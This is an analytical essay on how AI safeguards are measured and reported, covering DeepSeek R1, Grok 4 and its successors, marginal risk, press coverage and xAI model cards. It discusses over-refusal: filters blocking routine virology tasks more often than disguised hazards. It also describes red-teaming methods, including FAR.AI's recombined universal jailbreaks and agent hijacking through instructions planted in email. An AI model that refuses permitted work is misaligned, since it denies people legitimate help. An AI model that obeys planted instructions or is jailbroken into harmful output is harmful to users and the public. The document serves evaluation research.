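Such a person is also rarely trying to defeat safeguards, so the best measure for this kind of harm is how a model responds to plain requests. R1 without its filter did only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain requests in DeepSeek's tests, but the questions covered many subjects, so the average could hide a much worse result on self-harm.

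Fraud and harassment also depend more on scale than on expertise. If a million people used model A to write one scam message each, and the model raised each message's chance of working by 0.001, there would be about 1,000 more successful scams. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a model that poses almost no catastrophic risk could still do considerable harm if its safeguards are weak. An attack success rate on such requests is relevant evidence about ordinary misuse, but it does not measure catastrophic risk.

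### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman uses marginal risk to argue that misuse through a company's service is a relatively small problem, because a developer only has to stop its model from helping people more than open-weight models, weakly protected models and stolen models already do.

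The added chance of success in the formula depends on which models are already freely available. If one of them already adds 0.04, then Model B, which adds 0.05, contributes only 0.01 more. Without safeguards, B would cause 10 extra successes among 1,000 attempts instead of 50.

R1 probably added little risk when it came out in January 2025, because an easily jailbroken model was already available. Cisco's attack worked almost as well on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were also public.

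Grok 4's marginal risk is harder to judge. In July 2025, the other models that may have matched its biology knowledge had strong safeguards. If Grok 4 was as capable as they were, its weak refusals could have made it the easiest source of that level of help. Weak safeguards matter most when a model is the first with a given ability to have them, because no other model yet offers the same help as easily.

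Marginal risk is a poor guide for an industry if every company applies it separately. Once one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the others can each claim that dropping their own safeguards would add little. In August 2025, three companies' frameworks had clauses for this situation, which Stein-Perlman quotes:

- OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.
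- Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards because its own contribution to the risk would be small, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

xAI had no such clause. Anthropic's later CB-2 threshold avoids part of the problem by comparing models with AI from 2023.

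The argument also changes once an open-weight model catches up with one that has dangerous abilities. Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for such abilities, discussed this in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), written a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. He agreed that R1 had posed little specific risk, because the ability it had copied from OpenAI's o1 was general reasoning. But DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 within about four months of its preview, and he expected other developers to match Claude Opus 4 in the same way.

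Adler chose DeepSeek as his example because anyone can download its models, no one can enforce protections on them, and the company is outside US jurisdiction. The last point affects who could regulate such a model, but the first two would rule out any argument that its safeguards make it safe. A model that was as open as R1 and knew as much biology as Claude Opus 4 would be like model B with no safeguards.

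Adler also gives reasons why he might be wrong. Anthropic may have overestimated the danger of Claude Opus 4, few people want to harm others with biological weapons, and obtaining laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than he believes. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave some support to the first reason, though it was too small to settle the matter. Adler does not find it comforting to assume that Anthropic's assessment was mistaken.

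DeepSeek has since come closer to the scenario he described. Its V4 Pro is about as easy to jailbreak as R1 and about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI released with safeguards because it might have dangerous biological abilities. But an overall score doesn't show how much V4 Pro would help someone make a biological weapon.

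## What did governments, customers and the developers do with the results?

Journalists and officials often presented evidence of weak safeguards as evidence that the models were dangerous. Governments seem to have imposed their early restrictions on DeepSeek more because of data protection than because of jailbreaks. Microsoft made the most practical use of test results when it told customers to add safeguards to Grok 4. xAI now reports refusals and abilities separately, but none of its model cards states how capable a model would have to be to cross a threshold.

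### Three news reports

Enkrypt AI reported that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* begins with a different claim, that R1 is 11 times more likely "to be exploited by cybercriminals". Enkrypt AI counted harmful replies to its own prompts and had no data on what criminals do. The headline also treats the rate of harmful replies as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

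The headline also replaced o1 with "other AI chatbots". By Enkrypt AI's ratios, R1 produced harmful content about 2.5 times as often as GPT-4o and six times as often as Claude 3 Opus. TechRadar also wrote that R1 was 4.5 times more likely than its OpenAI counterpart to help cybercriminals create "dangerous hacking tools". That part of the test covered both malicious and insecure code. Insecure code is often an ordinary program with a flaw that mainly endangers its users.

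Fortune's coverage stayed closer to what Cisco had measured. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, wrote about holes in R1's safeguards and made no claim about the model's ability. But Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the lowest attack success rate of the six models (26%), and left out GPT-4o (86%) and Llama 3.1 405B (96%). Readers could easily have concluded that R1's safeguards were far weaker than those of every American model. The article also listed "recipes for chemical concoctions" among R1's answers, although Cisco had not reported whether any recipe would work.

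Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, about the US government's September 2025 evaluation, was the most careful of the three. It reported that DeepSeek's models posed risks to national security "even as they trail far behind American competitors", so readers learned about both safeguards and ability. But it overstated the certainty of the finding, because NIST had written only that the models' security shortcomings and censorship "may pose risks".

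### The OECD's incident entry

The OECD's incident database classifies NeuralTrust's jailbreak of Grok 4 as harm that has already happened. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the explanation for this classification, and the OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views.

The AI system's reasons contradict each other. It first describes the harm as "the potential for injury or harm to persons", which should make the jailbreak a hazard, but then concludes that the jailbreak shows realised harm and "not just a potential risk". The entry lists five news articles, all about the same test, and the explanation attached to one of them again refers to potential harm.

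### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. TechRadar reported that Italy had opened an investigation and that France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and Portugal had followed. Taiwan banned government agencies from using DeepSeek, South Korea began examining the company's data practices, and NASA blocked it on federal devices. A proposed US law would allow heavy fines and prison for Americans who used it.

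TechRadar attributed the investigations and bans to "privacy and security concerns" and did not link any of them to a jailbreak result. South Korea's inquiry was explicitly about data. News of NASA's decision came out on 31 January, the day Cisco and Enkrypt AI published their figures, so NASA is unlikely to have relied on them. "Security" could also refer to a data breach the week before that exposed more than a million records. Nothing in this account suggests that jailbreak tests played a role, though that can't be ruled out without the wording of the official orders.

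Banning DeepSeek from official devices keeps government data off the company's servers, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading R1's weights and using them to get harmful answers. An agency that ran R1 on its own computers would avoid sending data to DeepSeek, but the model's refusals would still be weak.

Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios that he hoped CAISI's September 2025 evaluation would win more support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The evaluation's hijacking results are relevant to that bill because an agent that obeys instructions planted in an email could leak a department's login details. The 94% jailbreak rate matters less, since few civil servants would ask the model for help with a crime at work.

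### The Commerce Secretary's statement

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, used the evaluation to argue against foreign AI in general. In the NIST press release, he said that American AI dominates and DeepSeek trails far behind. He added that the weakness was more than technical and showed why depending on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The weakness Lutnick had just described was poor performance, which counts as lower risk under dangerous-capability thresholds because a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to an attacker. His claim that foreign AI is dangerous to rely on makes more sense as a warning to people who depend on DeepSeek's products, and CAISI's hijacking results partly support that warning. But CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, so its results don't show that the claim is true of foreign AI in general.

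Some of the evidence in the press release is commercial. CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The download figure is somewhat relevant to risk, because weak safeguards matter more when more people use a model, but it doesn't show whether the models can help anyone cause serious harm.

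### Microsoft's warning to customers

Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service. On the model's Azure page, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warns that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and offered there, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

Microsoft advises Grok 4 customers to use both a safety message in the system prompt and Microsoft's content filter. It also tells them to run their own evaluations before putting the model into a product, because the filter may not cover every type of harm the model can produce. This is a sensible response to a poor jailbreak result. SplxAI's tests suggest that a system prompt would make a large difference, except with a customer who wants to misuse the model.

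Microsoft makes no claim about dangerous abilities in its notice. It refers customers to xAI's model card for more on Grok 4's evaluations and safety systems. The card reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's tests. Customers get no explanation of why Microsoft's warning differs from xAI's reassuring figure.

### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek did not immediately reply when Fortune asked for comment on Cisco's test. Its fullest public response was a safety report in *Nature* in September 2025, which dealt with safeguards, as Cisco's test had. After the 2025 tests, FAR.AI was still able to break DeepSeek's V4 Pro with an old public jailbreak.

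### xAI's model cards after Grok 4

xAI's reporting has changed over four later cards: the xAI card for Grok 4.1 from November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI is a newer trading name for xAI. The table compares them with the original Grok 4 card. The answer rates are for requests that the model should have refused.

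| Model | Answered, plain requests | Answered, with jailbreaks | Virology Capabilities Test | Statement about a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% to 1% | 60% to 71% | None |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 5% to 7% | 0% to 2% | 61% | None |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0% | 0% to 2% | 54% | Safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold" |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 1.1% | 0.73% | 65.5% | "Sub-threshold" knowledge |
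| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | 0.04% to 3.9% | 67.4% | "Below the FAIF safety thresholds" |

The figures aren't fully comparable over time because xAI changed its tests. For example, the Grok 4 answer rates cover only English, and the virology scores for Grok 4 and 4.1 leave out questions with images. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI gives Grok 4 a virology score of 55% instead of the original 60%, probably because xAI had added the image questions.

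xAI's cards generally keep ability and refusal apart. In every case, xAI ran the virology test without safeguards and measured refusals separately. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says it reports cyber capabilities and safeguard behaviour "as separate numbers", and that a higher virology score means more potential for misuse, not a better result. One exception is Biosecurity VCT, an internal companion to the virology test in the Grok 4.6 card, which combines questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse into a single accuracy score. Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%, but a reader can't tell how much of that reflects knowledge and how much reflects refusals.

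In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked. The Grok 4.1 model card gave figures, including a 20% miss rate on biology requests under attack. The Grok 4.20 card repeats the claim that the filter "refuses almost all direct requests" on restricted subjects but gives no filter results. The next two cards report refusals of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests for the whole system, and Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in xAI's internal tests. But Grok 4.6 has the additional filters only "on some deployment surfaces", so someone who reaches the model another way may face fewer safeguards.

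Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the malicious agent tasks in AgentHarm, up from 14% for Grok 4. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can be hijacked, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 33%. xAI also reports that when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, against 16% for Grok 4. The company attributes this increase to the model following system prompts more closely. SplxAI had shown that Grok 4 depended on its system prompt to refuse, and a model that obeys a protective prompt may also obey a hostile one. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 model cards list no results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo.

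None of the cards defines the threshold, either as a score or as a description of what someone could do with the model's help. xAI promised "quantitative thresholds" in the December 2025 version of its framework, but its 1-in-20 limit for biology and chemistry, since dropped, applied to the model's answers rather than its ability.

If the threshold is a score on the virology test, it must be above 67.4%, which is about three times what expert virologists averaged. In 2025, xAI called Grok 4's scores on this test superhuman and cited the model's biology ability as its reason for adding filters. In 2026, it treated a similar score as reassuring. The threshold may depend on several tests together or on evidence xAI has not published, but outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below the threshold without knowing what the threshold is.

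xAI's reassurance is also narrowly worded. According to the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards, the results indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", but xAI doesn't define "already-trained". If it means a specialist, the claim doesn't cover people with only basic training, who probably have more to gain from a model and are the focus of Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

The model cards suggest that Grok's hacking ability is close to that of models other companies consider dangerous. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws and build working exploits, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% without safeguards, against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates as High in cybersecurity. xAI says that Grok 4.6 improved mostly at defence rather than at complete attacks, and that outside evaluators confirmed its results using an unrestricted version of the model.

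### A low average and a cheap jailbreak

Two weeks after xAI reported that Grok 4.5 answered 0.73% of harmful requests made with jailbreaks, FAR.AI found that the model had the weakest safeguards of four leading models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. It estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

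| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The two findings about Grok 4.5 can both be true, because xAI reported an average over many attacks and FAR.AI looked for the ones that worked. In a made-up example, a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks, of which nine each work on 80% of requests and the rest never work. The average answer rate is 0.72%, but an attacker needs only one of the nine and can reuse it.

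FAR.AI's measure comes close to testing how much effort an attack takes, which an attack success rate leaves out. It measures only safeguards, though, and the dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a model with no universal jailbreak is not necessarily secure. The low price for hacking is more worrying because xAI's own tests put Grok 4.5 close to GPT-5.6 Sol in ability. Both figures are needed to support that concern.

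### LatchBio's test of disguised requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on jailbreak tests. LatchBio designed BioSecBench-Refusal to penalise blanket refusal as well. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. A good model should complete the routine tasks and refuse the red-team ones.

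Most models did badly in the first results, which predate Grok 4.6. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on disguised hazards, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), which LatchBio takes as a sign that most refusals were responses to alarming words. Routine virus research is full of such words, while the experts had written the hazardous tasks to avoid them. Company filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4% after reasoning about them.

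Grok 4.6 did much better. xAI reports that it refused 59.2% of the disguised hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, and that its average overall score was 62.1%. According to xAI, the score is a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × refusal rate × completion rate ÷ (refusal rate + completion rate)

A model that refused everything would complete no routine tasks and score zero. LatchBio instead describes the score as a weighted sum, which could still give such a model credit for its refusals. Grok 4.6 scores about 62% under either method because its two rates are so close together. The choice of method matters more for models that refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing.

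Even in its best result, Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about four in ten disguised hazardous tasks. xAI's card reports that the model refused 100% of dangerous biology requests in an internal test. The difference probably comes from how well the tasks hid their purpose, so the 100% figure doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who hides what a request is for.

LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's result to the model's reasoning. In two tasks, for example, the model recognised viral genomes that the testers had split into fragments. A model has to know a good deal of biology to refuse such requests, so the test partly measures ability. A model that fails may have weak safeguards, or it may not understand the material, in which case it probably couldn't help an attacker much either. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a model's answers could do.

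LatchBio found that the version of Grok 4.6 xAI was serving by 1 September did significantly better on its benchmark than the versions it had tested earlier, but neither company's post gives the earlier scores. xAI had released the model on 12 August and revised its card on 17 August, correcting several results without mentioning a new version. "Grok 4.6" therefore refers to models that behave differently, so the rates in the card may not describe the version LatchBio praised. LatchBio had published its benchmark before Grok 4.6 came out, so xAI could have used it to improve the model's refusals, though neither company reports that it did. By late September, xAI had moved on to Grok 4.7, which *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as having further safety improvements.
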